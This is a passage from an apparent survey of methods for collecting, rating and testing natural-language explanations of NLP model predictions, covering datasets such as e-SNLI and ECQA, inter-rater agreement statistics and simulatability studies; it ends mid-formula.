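People who agree on a label often have different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts e-SNLI explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, including word meaning, logical conflict, information missing from the premise, and knowledge of how the world usually works. Of 1,002 items with three explanations each, 61.2% had more than one kind of reasoning. The share was highest for entailment, at 78%, and lowest for neutral, at 48%. One trained annotator did the sorting, but a second agreed closely on a separate sample (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.862).

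In one of its examples, two workers highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Both reasons are acceptable, but they share few words. This helps explain the low overlap score reported earlier between e-SNLI writers. Explanations were less similar for items that had more kinds of reasoning.

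If each item has only one human explanation, a model that gives a different good reason will look wrong. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to collect the extra explanations for validation and test items, where they serve as references, as Camburu and colleagues did. Wiegreffe and Marasović expect several explanations per item to help in training as well.

### Judging, editing and documenting

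Few projects have a second group of people check the explanations, but Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend it. In what they call collect-and-judge, the second group rates each explanation and the developer drops the poor ones. In collect-and-edit, the second group rewrites the explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović favour editing because each explanation then contains more than one person's language. The best evidence they cite is from a related task, where Bowman and colleagues found that people who edited existing hypotheses for inference pairs left fewer artefacts than people who wrote them from scratch. Rejected explanations and unedited drafts can also serve as examples of bad explanations.

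The dataset e-SNLI-VE shows what can happen without this step. The premises of SNLI were photo captions, and an earlier dataset, SNLI-VE, replaced each caption with its photo and kept the hypotheses. To build e-SNLI-VE, researchers combined SNLI-VE with the explanations from e-SNLI. But the people who wrote the hypotheses had never seen the photos. For the dog pair, the photo might show a small track behind someone's house, which would make both the label and the explanation wrong. In the validation and test sets, e-SNLI-VE corrected the neutral pairs, but it left the errors in the training set.

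Finally, the developer should publish the exact instructions or a screenshot of the interface, and list every constraint on the writers. Wiegreffe and Marasović also want the documentation to separate the requirements for any valid explanation from those added for convenience. For example, self-contained explanations suit a model that predicts the label from the explanation alone, but a valid explanation can depend on the input.

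### Justifying a label and explaining a model

These steps improve the text, but a worker explaining the dog pair still sees only two sentences and the label "contradiction". No model has made a prediction yet, so the worker's explanation can't be evidence of how a model reached one.

Aggarwal and colleagues say they explain the gold answer "in a model oblivious fashion". The CoS-E instructions were confusing because workers saw the correct answer, but the question they were given was, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" In e-SNLI, the writers explained labels that other people had chosen, so their explanations aren't even direct evidence of why those people chose those labels.

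Scores that use this text as a reference therefore measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

The text can still teach a model what a good explanation looks like. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues replaced 115 crowd-written explanations in GPT-3's prompts with their own carefully written ones. On the CoS-E questions, raters preferred the resulting explanations 79.6% of the time, against 6.9% for those prompted with CoS-E text. On e-SNLI, where the crowd's explanations were better, raters preferred them 42.4% of the time, against 30.8%. A developer who plans to prompt a large model may get more from a hundred good explanations than from ten thousand careless ones.

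Human explanations can also supply knowledge, though the evidence for this is weaker. When Rajani and colleagues gave their classifier human explanations only during training, validation accuracy rose 1.7 points to 65.5%, a gain of about 16 questions out of 950 that could easily be chance. When the classifier also received human explanations at test time, accuracy reached 89.8%. But the people who wrote those explanations knew the answer, and 58% of the explanations contain it, so much of this gain probably comes from copying the answer from the explanation.

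### When a model writes the first draft

Writing by hand is slow. For *DRInQ* (2026), 16 screened writers took an average of 2 minutes and 4 seconds to write each short conversational context, for comparison with machine-written ones. At $15 an hour, the rate that Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues paid their raters, each item would cost about 52 cents, and a dataset the size of e-SNLI about $315,000. Explaining a sentence pair may well be quicker than inventing a conversation, but the cost would still be considerable.

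Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write the explanations and asked people to judge them. They point out that yes-or-no judgments are cheaper and faster to collect than written explanations. A developer can also combine several people's judgments of the same explanation and use their agreement to spot careless raters, which is much harder with free text. GPT-3 received the gold label in its prompt, so its explanations justify that label, as the crowd workers' explanations do.

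A model can cheaply draft several explanations per item, but they may all use the same kind of reasoning. *LiTEx* tries to prevent this by giving the model descriptions and examples of eight kinds of reasoning. With these, GPT-4o's explanations scored 0.323 on a measure of word sequences shared with human explanations, compared with 0.272 when it saw only the sentence pair and label. Having it predict highlights first didn't help (0.269). The gain is modest, and similarity to human wording isn't the same as quality.

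There is less evidence about people editing the drafts. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Better Software Explanations*, tested this on replies to software users' questions, which are a different kind of explanation. Six practitioners wrote some replies by hand and others with a tool that drafted the text, checked it against a guideline and suggested revisions. They were 24.4% faster on average with the tool, but with so few writers the difference was only a statistical trend. In a follow-up survey, 17 people gave the tool-supported replies significantly higher satisfaction ratings (p = 0.003).

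Those ratings may reflect the wording more than the content. Obaidi and colleagues cite a study in which readers sometimes preferred a language model's incorrect answers because they were well written. They measured time and satisfaction but not variety, which model drafts seem most likely to harm. Earlier research cited in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* found that human and model text differ systematically in sentence length and range of vocabulary. An editor who corrects only the errors in a draft will leave most of the model's phrasing in place, so a dataset made this way could have its own artefacts, because one model would have drafted every item. A developer can check for this by saving each draft alongside its edited version and having people write some explanations from scratch for comparison.

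## Asking people to rate explanations

When a model drafts its own explanations, its developer will mostly want people to rate them. Raters can mark an explanation as acceptable or not, score separate attributes such as truth and relevance, or choose the better of two explanations. All three formats measure how plausible an explanation seems to people, not how faithfully it describes the way the model made its prediction.

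### Choosing a format

Wiegreffe and colleagues used all three formats in their 2021 study of explanations written by GPT-3 and recorded how long raters took.

| Format | Time and pay | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no acceptability | 7 to 8 seconds, 4 cents per explanation | Whether the explanation meets the rater's own standard | What that standard is, and why an explanation failed |
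| Scores on separate attributes | About a minute, 25 cents per explanation | Particular strengths and faults | How much each one matters to the rater |
| Head-to-head choice | About 30 seconds, 12 cents per pair | Which explanation is better | Whether either is good enough |

With three raters per item, 250 yes-or-no items would cost about $30, 250 pairs $90, and 250 sets of attribute scores $187.50, before the platform's fees.

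A yes-or-no verdict depends on how strict each rater is. For the dog pair, one person might accept the race-track sentence as true and relevant while another rejects it over the word "usually", even if they agree about everything in the sentence. Asking raters to choose between two explanations reduces this problem because each rater applies the same standard to both, but the one they choose can still be bad. Wiegreffe and colleagues let raters answer "both equally good" or "both equally bad", but they report a single figure for ties, so readers can't tell how many were good and how many were bad.

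Raters can also rank the same explanations differently depending on the format. In head-to-head choices, they split almost evenly between GPT-3's explanations and those in ECQA (45.7% to 44.5%). When they judged explanations one at a time, about three-quarters of the verdicts on GPT-3's were favourable, compared with just over half for ECQA's. Raters often thought the ECQA paragraphs contained too much information, which may bother people less when the alternative is a short sentence containing very little. A developer comparing two systems should therefore collect some yes-or-no verdicts as well as head-to-head choices.

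Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, used a compromise to rate explanations of answers about images. Raters said whether the explanation justified the answer (yes, weak yes, weak no or no, scored 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0), then ticked any faults from a short list. On e-SNLI-VE, raters said 28.7% of the models' explanations justified the answer insufficiently, 21.3% misdescribed the image and 12.8% made no sense. The average score can hide disagreement, since three votes of "weak no" give 1/3, the same as one "yes" and two votes of "no".

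Raters also scored a human-written explanation for each item without knowing which one it was. Those scores give later studies a common reference point for interpreting model scores. On e-SNLI-VE, the best model scored 68.9 out of 100, compared with 76.2 for the human explanations. Evaluating one model on one dataset, with 300 items and three raters each, cost $108 to $117.

### Wording the attribute questions

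Wiegreffe and colleagues went through three or four versions of their questions. In the final version, raters first saw the explanation on its own and said whether it was true, partly true or false, or whether they needed more information to judge. This gave scores for two attributes, factuality and generality (whether a reader can judge the statement without context). Raters also said whether the explanation was grammatical. They then saw the input and label and said whether the explanation added new information, whether that information supported the label, and whether there was too little, enough or too much of it. A separate round collected ratings for the seventh attribute, overall acceptability.

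Withholding the label at first is a good idea, because a rater who knows the label may be too generous to a false statement that supports it.

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 3,500 explanations on eight criteria, with five raters per explanation. Raters judged which answer each explanation supported, rather than whether it supported the given answer, and they agreed on this more than on anything else. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

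| Question | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which answer does it support? | 0.866 |
| Does it show the difference between the answers? | 0.784 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.655 |
| How good is it overall, from 1 to 5 stars? | 0.613 |
| How much new information does it add? | 0.442 |
| Does it contain anything unnecessary? | 0.433 |
| Are its facts true? | 0.399 |
| Is it well written? | 0.365 |

The more recent rating form in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has several flaws. Raters score coverage, non-redundancy and non-contradiction from 1 to 7, then rank the explanations overall. The bands are 1–3 for very bad, 3–5 for passable and 5–7 for good, so a score of 3 or 5 belongs to two bands. Under non-redundancy, raters penalize repetition, irrelevance, violations of common sense and anything that doesn't appear in the input, so a strict rater would mark down the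 race-track sentence for using outside knowledge. For coverage, raters must decide whether the explanation gives the main reason for the prediction, which is a question about faithfulness that they can't answer.

### Which label to show

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the gold label to explain and showed raters the same label. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the predicted label. They told raters to treat the gold label as correct even if they disagreed, and hid the other answer options to make this easier. This let them use a random sample of the dataset. Kayser and colleagues and Marasović and colleagues instead had raters score only explanations of correct predictions, which can make a model look better than it is.

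The drawback is that raters never judge an explanation of an actual prediction. When GPT-3 answered the questions itself, it got only 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on the inference task. Yet raters accepted its explanations about as often for questions it got wrong as for those it got right. Many of the accepted explanations therefore justified an answer that GPT-3 would not have given. If it had labelled the dog pair "neutral", raters would still have seen an explanation for "contradiction" instead of its reason for "neutral".

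To evaluate explanations of actual predictions, the developer should show raters the predicted label with the model's explanation, and include wrong predictions in the sample. Raters can first say which label the explanation supports, as in ACORN, and then see the model's label. Asking separately whether the label is correct and whether the explanation makes a reasonable case for it should reduce the bias that Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed. Some bias will probably remain, so the developer should report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately. Brassard and colleagues treat a mismatch between the supported answer and the predicted one as a sign of unfaithfulness, but a match doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful.

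Kayser and colleagues deal with wrong predictions by giving their explanations a score of zero. The overall score is

overall score = task accuracy × average score of explanations for correct answers

Giving zero to explanations of wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On one dataset of questions about images, the model RVT had better explanations than the model PJ-X (67.1 against 65.4) but lower accuracy (68.6% against 76.4%). Its overall score was therefore lower, at 46.0 against 49.9. The rule stops a model from doing well with a few good explanations and many wrong answers, but it also gives zero to an explanation that reveals a mistake. For example, "The track could be in the dog's own yard" is useful if the model has labelled the dog pair neutral.

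Their raters also had to answer each question before seeing the explanations, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who answered wrongly. This excludes people who misunderstood the item, but when the item is ambiguous it also excludes people with a different but defensible answer. When three of the researchers labelled 100 e-SNLI-VE items themselves, all three agreed on only 54.

### What raters preferred in 2021

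Wiegreffe and colleagues ran their main comparisons on 250 items per dataset, with three raters per item. They tested GPT-3 with both sets of prompt examples described earlier, the crowd workers' and their own.

| Dataset | Examples in GPT-3's prompt | Preferred the dataset's explanation | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd-written | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
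| CoS-E | Researcher-written | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | Crowd-written | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | Researcher-written | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | Crowd-written | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | Researcher-written | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

Better examples helped on every dataset. When raters compared the two GPT-3 versions directly on ECQA questions, they chose the one with researcher-written examples 74.7% of the time and the other 15.9%. The low alphas mean that these shares average quite varied opinions. Each comparison also had only 7 to 17 workers, so a few people with unusual tastes could have moved the results by several points.

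The attribute scores may explain these preferences. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-3's explanations averaged about 1.0 for grammar on both tasks, but only 0.1 for new information, compared with 0.6 for ECQA and 0.2 for e-SNLI. On support for the label, GPT-3's explanations scored 0.5, higher than CoS-E's (−0.3) but lower than ECQA's (0.7). On the inference task, they scored −0.1, lower than e-SNLI's (0.2).

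No attribute came close to determining acceptability. The rank correlations with acceptability were 0.31 for grammar, 0.25 for generality, 0.22 for supporting the label, 0.17 for factuality, 0.16 for the amount of information and 0.05 for new information. Raters may still care about new information despite its low correlation. They judged acceptability in a separate round, so an explanation's acceptability and attribute scores may have come from different people, and inconsistent ratings push any correlation towards zero. On CommonsenseQA, raters also judged support only when they had already found new information, so the support scores leave out explanations without new information.

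ACORN suggests the opposite. In a model predicting the overall star rating from the other criteria, new information accounted for 58% of the predictive importance, factuality for 20% and good writing for only 7%. The same five people filled in the whole form, so a good overall impression could have raised all their scores. ACORN also used majority ratings, which are less noisy, and let raters judge new information on four levels instead of yes or no. Its result is probably closer to what raters value, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

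Brassard and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a newer model than GPT-3. Its explanations for CommonsenseQA averaged 3.20 stars, slightly above ECQA's 3.05, even though GPT-3.5's explanations almost never contrasted the right answer with the wrong ones. On a set of cause-and-effect questions, carefully collected human explanations scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5's (4.32 against 4.21).

### Measuring agreement

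Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

For yes-or-no verdicts, D_observed is the share of rater pairs who gave the same item different verdicts. D_expected is about 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "yes" votes.

Wiegreffe and colleagues published enough vote counts to work through an example. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each of 250 test items, and three raters judged each explanation.

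| Task | Nobody accepted | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 298 | 227 | 328 | 397 |
| SNLI | 678 | 225 | 166 | 181 |

For CommonsenseQA, 55.3% of the votes were "yes", so D_expected is 2 × 0.553 × 0.447 = 0.494. The raters split on 555 of the 1,250 explanations. In a split, two of the three pairs of raters disagree, so D_observed is (555/1,250) × (2/3) = 0.296. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.296/0.494 = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.50 for SNLI.

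*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.67 as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Only two of ACORN's eight questions reach it.

Alpha can also be misleadingly low when nearly all items get the same score. Suppose two raters check 100 explanations for grammar, and each marks a different two as ungrammatical. They agree on 96, yet alpha is −0.02, because two people who almost always say "yes" would agree about that often by chance. Wiegreffe and colleagues got an alpha of −0.01 for the grammar of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, almost all of which raters found grammatical. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored a language model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5 and were within a point of each other at least 89% of the time on every scale. The paper reports that Cohen's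 kappa was unstable because most scores were identical. A study should therefore report the raw agreement and the distribution of scores alongside alpha.

### Combining several ratings

Suppose each of three independent raters accepts an explanation with probability 0.7:

all three accept: 0.7³ = 34.3%

at least two accept: 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

The acceptance rate more than doubles when the rule changes from unanimous to majority acceptance. Using five raters widens the gap, as the chance of unanimous acceptance falls to 16.8% and the chance that a majority accepts rises to 83.7%. Two studies are therefore hard to compare unless they used the same rule and the same number of raters.

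Raters' votes aren't independent, because some explanations are plainly better than others. If everyone accepted the same 70% of explanations and nobody accepted the rest, the majority and unanimity rules would both give 70%. Real data fall between this full agreement and independence. For CommonsenseQA, independent votes with the same average would make 16.9% of explanations unanimously acceptable, but the actual figure is 31.8%. The majority rule gives 58% either way. For SNLI, independent votes would make 2.5% unanimously acceptable, but the actual figure is 14.5%.

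Those counts include four explanations per item that GPT-3 sampled at random. When GPT-3 instead chose the most likely word each time, a majority of the three raters accepted 77.9% of its explanations on CommonsenseQA, and all three accepted 46.3%. For SNLI, the figures were 51.0% and 31.5%. Requiring unanimity makes sense for a product that shows explanations to many people whose standards are unknown. For comparing systems, the share of "yes" votes discards less information than either the majority or the unanimity rule.

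When the ratings are numbers, averaging them gives a more reliable score. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the reliability of an average over k raters is roughly

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

*Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) reports measured values of r. Five pathologists and three other clinicians rated explanatory text by several models. The best single-rater reliability was 0.138 for the pathologists and 0.226 for the clinicians. The reliability of each group's averaged scores was 0.444 and 0.466, about what the formula predicts. Reaching 0.8 would take about 25 pathologists or 14 clinicians.

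Few projects can afford that for every item. A small panel may be enough to compare averages over hundreds of explanations, because individual errors partly cancel out, but not to establish that a particular explanation is good. Brassard and colleagues checked how closely smaller panels reproduced the majority ratings of all five raters. The rank correlation was 0.91 with four raters, 0.89 with three and about 0.81 with two. The smaller panels were drawn from the same five people, so these figures overstate how well a new panel would do. Even so, adding a third rater seems to help more than adding a fourth. Adding a language model as an extra rater helped less than adding a person. A later section covers model judges.

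### Noise or real disagreement

Low agreement can mean that raters were careless, or that attentive people want different things from an explanation. Alpha alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose one rater gives three explanations 5, 4 and 3 stars, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. They never give the same explanation the same score, but they rank the three identically. Averaging their scores works well if both rate every explanation, but if they rate different ones, a system can score two stars lower just because it got the stricter rater.

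Expert raters apparently often disagree. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five expert annotators rated models' analyses of financial reports, and their scores varied more between raters than between items. The researchers attributed this to different personal standards, so they used averages and statistical models that adjust for each rater instead of treating any single score as the truth.

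In Wardatzky and colleagues' study, 216 people rated a model's explanations of film recommendations, and their agreement was low (alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11). They disagreed even about explanations that language models had rated consistently, so a few ambiguous items can't account for the low agreement. Some of the disagreement surely reflected real differences between raters, since one question was whether the film suited their taste.

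Showing each rater a few of the same items again later is a simple way to tell random scoring from real disagreement, because a rater who repeats an unpopular score probably means it. Studies often remove unusual raters without making this distinction. Wiegreffe and colleagues discarded and replaced a rater's work if the rater was implausibly fast or if removing the work substantially raised alpha. The speed check is sensible, but the alpha rule can remove a careful rater with a minority opinion, and it inflates the reported agreement. ACORN's higher agreement may also be partly due to selection, since the researchers hand-picked 28 raters from 700 applicants. Developers should keep every individual vote and report agreement before and after removing anyone.

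### Fluency, length and expertise

To separate fluency from content, Brassard and colleagues had GPT-3.5 polish the writing of some explanations without asking it to add anything. For CoS-E, the share that raters found well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the average overall score rose only from 1.89 to 2.06 stars. Many CoS-E explanations have little content to polish. On the cause-and-effect questions, polishing raised the score from 2.38 to 2.81 stars, while the rating for new information barely changed. The polished versions covered only part of each set, so these aren't exact before-and-after comparisons, but they suggest that good writing can raise an explanation's score by a few tenths of a star.

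Length was more clearly related to ratings in the film study, where longer explanations received higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46), as did those that were harder to read. The highest-rated explanations averaged 3.63 out of 5. The language model gpt-oss wrote them without information about the viewer's history or how the system had chosen the film, so the connections they described were made up. One-sentence explanations based on the system's actual path to the recommendation averaged 3.12. The researchers didn't vary length separately from content, so readers may have liked the extra detail rather than the length itself.

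Longer explanations aren't always better, as the complaints about ECQA's paragraphs show. To check whether length affects ratings, a study can report how often the longer explanation wins or set the same word limit for both systems. Having someone check the claims against a source is a safer way to assess truth than adding another rating question.

Experts are better able to check claims in their own field, but they don't necessarily agree with each other more than crowd workers do, as the pathology and finance studies found. Their preferences can also depend on their role. The pathologists rated one model's text more favourably than the clinicians did. If both groups will read the explanations, the developer should recruit both and report their ratings separately, since a combined average would hide the difference.

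## Testing whether explanations help people

A rater can approve an explanation that is of no use to them. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give people a task and compare their answers with and without the explanation. The task can be the one the model was doing or predicting what the model will do.

| Procedure | What the person answers | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before and after | The model's own task, without the explanation and then with it | The gold label |
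| Simulation | Which label the model gave this input | The model's label |
| Counterfactual simulation | What the model will output for a related input | The model's output for that input |

The before-and-after test and simulation can give opposite results when the model is wrong. Suppose a model labels the dog pair "neutral" and explains, "The track could be in the dog's own yard." A person who had answered "contradiction" reads this and switches to "neutral". The explanation has done harm in the before-and-after test, but it has helped in simulation because the person now predicts the model's output correctly.

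### Answering before and after

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, ran the before-and-after test on two sets of questions. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. OBQA has multiple-choice science questions. The researchers avoided natural language inference and CommonsenseQA because people already outperform the models on those tasks and so have little to learn from an explanation.

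Five crowd workers answered each question, read an explanation generated by one of three models, and answered again. Write y for the gold answer, h for the majority's answer before reading and hₑ for the majority's answer afterwards:

useful: h ≠ y and hₑ = y

not useful: hₑ ≠ y

unsure: h = y and hₑ = y

| Questions and model | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, all three models | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
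| StrategyQA, GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| StrategyQA, T5 with 3 billion parameters | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| StrategyQA, T5-large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| OBQA, all three models | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

"Not useful" covers both people who were right until the explanation misled them and people who were wrong all along. On StrategyQA, the majority answered 65.0% of the questions correctly after reading the explanations. Its accuracy before reading them was 47.2% plus the share of questions it first got right and then got wrong, which could be anywhere from 0 to 35.0%. The published shares are therefore consistent with anything from a 17.8-point gain in accuracy to a 17.2-point loss. Reporting the two groups separately would show how much accuracy changed.

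The "useful" share may also include answers that became correct by chance. On a yes-or-no question, someone who guesses both times goes from wrong to right a quarter of the time. A control group that answered twice without seeing an explanation would show how much of the 17.8% comes from people changing their answers on their own.

Other measures could not replace the test. T5-large answered the most StrategyQA questions correctly (67.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-3) but had the smallest share of useful explanations. Overall, whether the model answered correctly had almost no association with the three categories (0.036 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OBQA, where 1 would mean that one determined the other). Similarity to a human-written explanation, measured with BERTScore, which compares word vectors, had almost no association with them either (0.041 and 0.055). People also judged eight properties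 of the explanations, including factual truth, new information and conciseness, but no single property or pair of properties was a sufficient guide to usefulness.

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether people could apply an explanation to new questions. GPT-3 wrote the questions and crowd workers checked them. Some rephrased the original question, some needed similar reasoning about something else, and some reversed the original answer. For example, "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" became "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?" People answered each new question before and after reading the explanation of the original one. Useful explanations raised their accuracy, while "not useful" ones often lowered it, so at least some of those must be misleading.

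The researchers turned this finding into an automatic score, GEN-U, which replaces the people with two small T5 models. One sees only the new question, and the other also sees the original question's explanation. Each new question i gets a score:

sᵢ = 1 if the answer is wrong without the explanation and right with it

sᵢ = 0 if the answer is right both times

sᵢ = −1 if the answer is wrong with the explanation

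GEN-U is the most common of these scores, so an explanation with scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, −1 and −1 gets 0. Its association with human utility was 0.227, which is better than the measures above but still low. Like the human categories, it also fails to distinguish explanations that don't help from those that mislead, since both get −1.

When the researchers trained T5-large with GEN-U as the reward, the share of useful explanations rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the "not useful" share fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. They describe the second change as getting rid of 4% of misleading explanations, although some may have been unhelpful rather than misleading. The test set has about 458 questions, judging by the number of new questions written for it, so the first change is about 9 questions and the second about 18. Both may well be due to chance. The model's accuracy fell by two points, or about 9 questions.

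### Predicting the model's output

In simulation, an observer sees an input and guesses the model's label, then reads the explanation and guesses again. Over n inputs, the explanation's effect is

effect = (correct guesses with the explanation − correct guesses without it) / n

The subtraction is necessary because people can often predict a good model's answers by solving the problem themselves. The T5 model described earlier labelled about 91% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, so an observer who knew the right labels would predict its answers about 91% of the time without any explanation. The most informative inputs are therefore those the model gets wrong.

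Label leakage makes simulation too easy, because the observer can guess the label from the explanation's wording without learning how the model works. Even without leakage, learning about a model this way is tedious, because the observer needs a new explanation for every input. The next section covers trained models that take the observer's place and corrections for leakage.

### Predicting its output on other inputs

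Counterfactual simulation avoids much of this by asking about an input that the explanation wasn't written for. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect another "yes" to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but GPT-4 answered "no". A rater could reasonably approve the explanation, but it gives the wrong idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

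Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten related questions for each StrategyQA explanation. Three crowd workers decided whether the explanation logically implied an answer to each question. The researchers asked about implication rather than prediction because people disagreed about what they could predict. After reading that a monkey would not outlive a human because of their average lifespans, some thought they could predict the answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and others didn't. Workers could fill gaps with common knowledge, so "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores.

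About 59% of the questions had a predictable answer. Call this set C, and write h(x′) for the answer people inferred for question x′ and M(x′) for the model's actual answer:

precision = (number of questions in C where h(x′) = M(x′)) / |C|

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in C

Generality is higher when the explanation applies to more varied questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", although it is false. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.05), so an explanation that lets people make many predictions doesn't necessarily lead to correct ones.

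| Precision | GPT-3.5, explanation first | GPT-3.5, answer first | GPT-4, explanation first | GPT-4, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing the reply people preferred | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

People agreed poorly with one another on the second task, so GPT-4 made the predictions there. The order of explanation and answer made little difference, even though only an explanation that comes first can influence the answer. (The paper's text says that explaining first did slightly better on StrategyQA and slightly worse on the other task, but its table shows the opposite.)

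The measure can detect bad explanations. When the researchers made the models explain the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But it doesn't measure how well people would have predicted the model without the explanation. The models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, someone who knew the answers would predict about three-quarters of the outputs, so a precision of 80% may mean that the explanations helped very little.

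Later studies added the missing comparison. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both human users and model judges predict the output first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also shows the observer the model's original answer in both phases, which usefully prevents an explanation from improving predictions just by revealing that answer.

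In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two Qwen models explained their own mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. Five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, then used the explanations to predict how the Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. The explanations didn't improve the predictions. After further training (covered in a later section), the explanations helped the weaker of the five models predict better but made the stronger ones predict worse, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Only models made predictions in this study, so people might respond differently.

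Nobody can predict the exact wording of open-ended output such as summaries. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore gives an explanation credit for narrowing down the possible outputs. For example, someone who reads "the summary should include the key event" can expect a summary of an article about the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony to mention the ceremony. Chen and colleagues had instead suggested having the observer pick the model's real output from a set of fakes.

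### Do people's ratings predict usefulness?

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. They compared four explanations of each question, from two models in two orders, and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012). The raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388, so the researchers argue that noisy annotation can't account for the result. I am less sure, because each explanation's precision depends on only about six questions. The precision scores are therefore noisy as well, and noise would hide a modest relationship. The result still suggests that plausibility ratings are a poor way to choose between decent explanations of the same answer.

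Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared human ratings of explanations with whether the explanations helped a BERT classifier, rather than a person, choose the right answer. They trained one version of GPT-2 only to write explanations and another to predict labels as well. On ECQA, three of the researchers judged 28.5% of the first model's explanations to be valid reasoning, against 10.7% of the second's. But the classifier scored about the same when trained on either model's explanations, 46.0% with the first's and 46.8% with the second's, compared with 33.8% without any.

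One possible reason is that made-up details can serve as hints. One question was about how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the answer option was "painful memories". The first model's explanation was "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is reasonable but adds nothing. The second model's explanation was that a person in fear of being embarrassed "is called a bad person". This is nonsense, but "embarrassed" might point the classifier towards a better option. A person would probably find it less helpful. The finding also comes from only one dataset. On e-SNLI, the two models' explanations were about equal in ratings and usefulness, and the classifier did best with no explanation.

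### Following explanations of wrong answers

In many products, people see the model's answer and its explanation together and decide whether to accept the answer. The explanation should make them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 crowd workers. Two of their tasks used highlights on reviews, and the third used written explanations for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people (65% against 67%), so that each could correct the other's mistakes. One of the researchers wrote the explanations by condensing a test-preparation book's reasons for the right answers, then writing supporting arguments in the same style for the wrong ones.

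About 100 people per condition answered 20 LSAT questions each. Seeing the model's answer and its confidence improved their accuracy by a fifth compared with working alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy, because people did better when the model was right but worse when it was wrong. They still liked the explanations. In one version, the model also argued for a second option when its confidence was low, and 63% of participants found its help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the answer and confidence.

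*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested model-generated explanations. Crowd workers judged the truth of claims that other people had written to be deceptive. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) judged 78% of these claims correctly. Each condition had 16 people, who judged 20 claims each.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
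|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people did about equally well with the explanation (74%) and the passages (73%), and the explanation took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the tie depends on how often ChatGPT is right. If r is that share, the explanation gives better accuracy than the passages when

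87r + 35(1 − r) > 79r + 54(1 − r)

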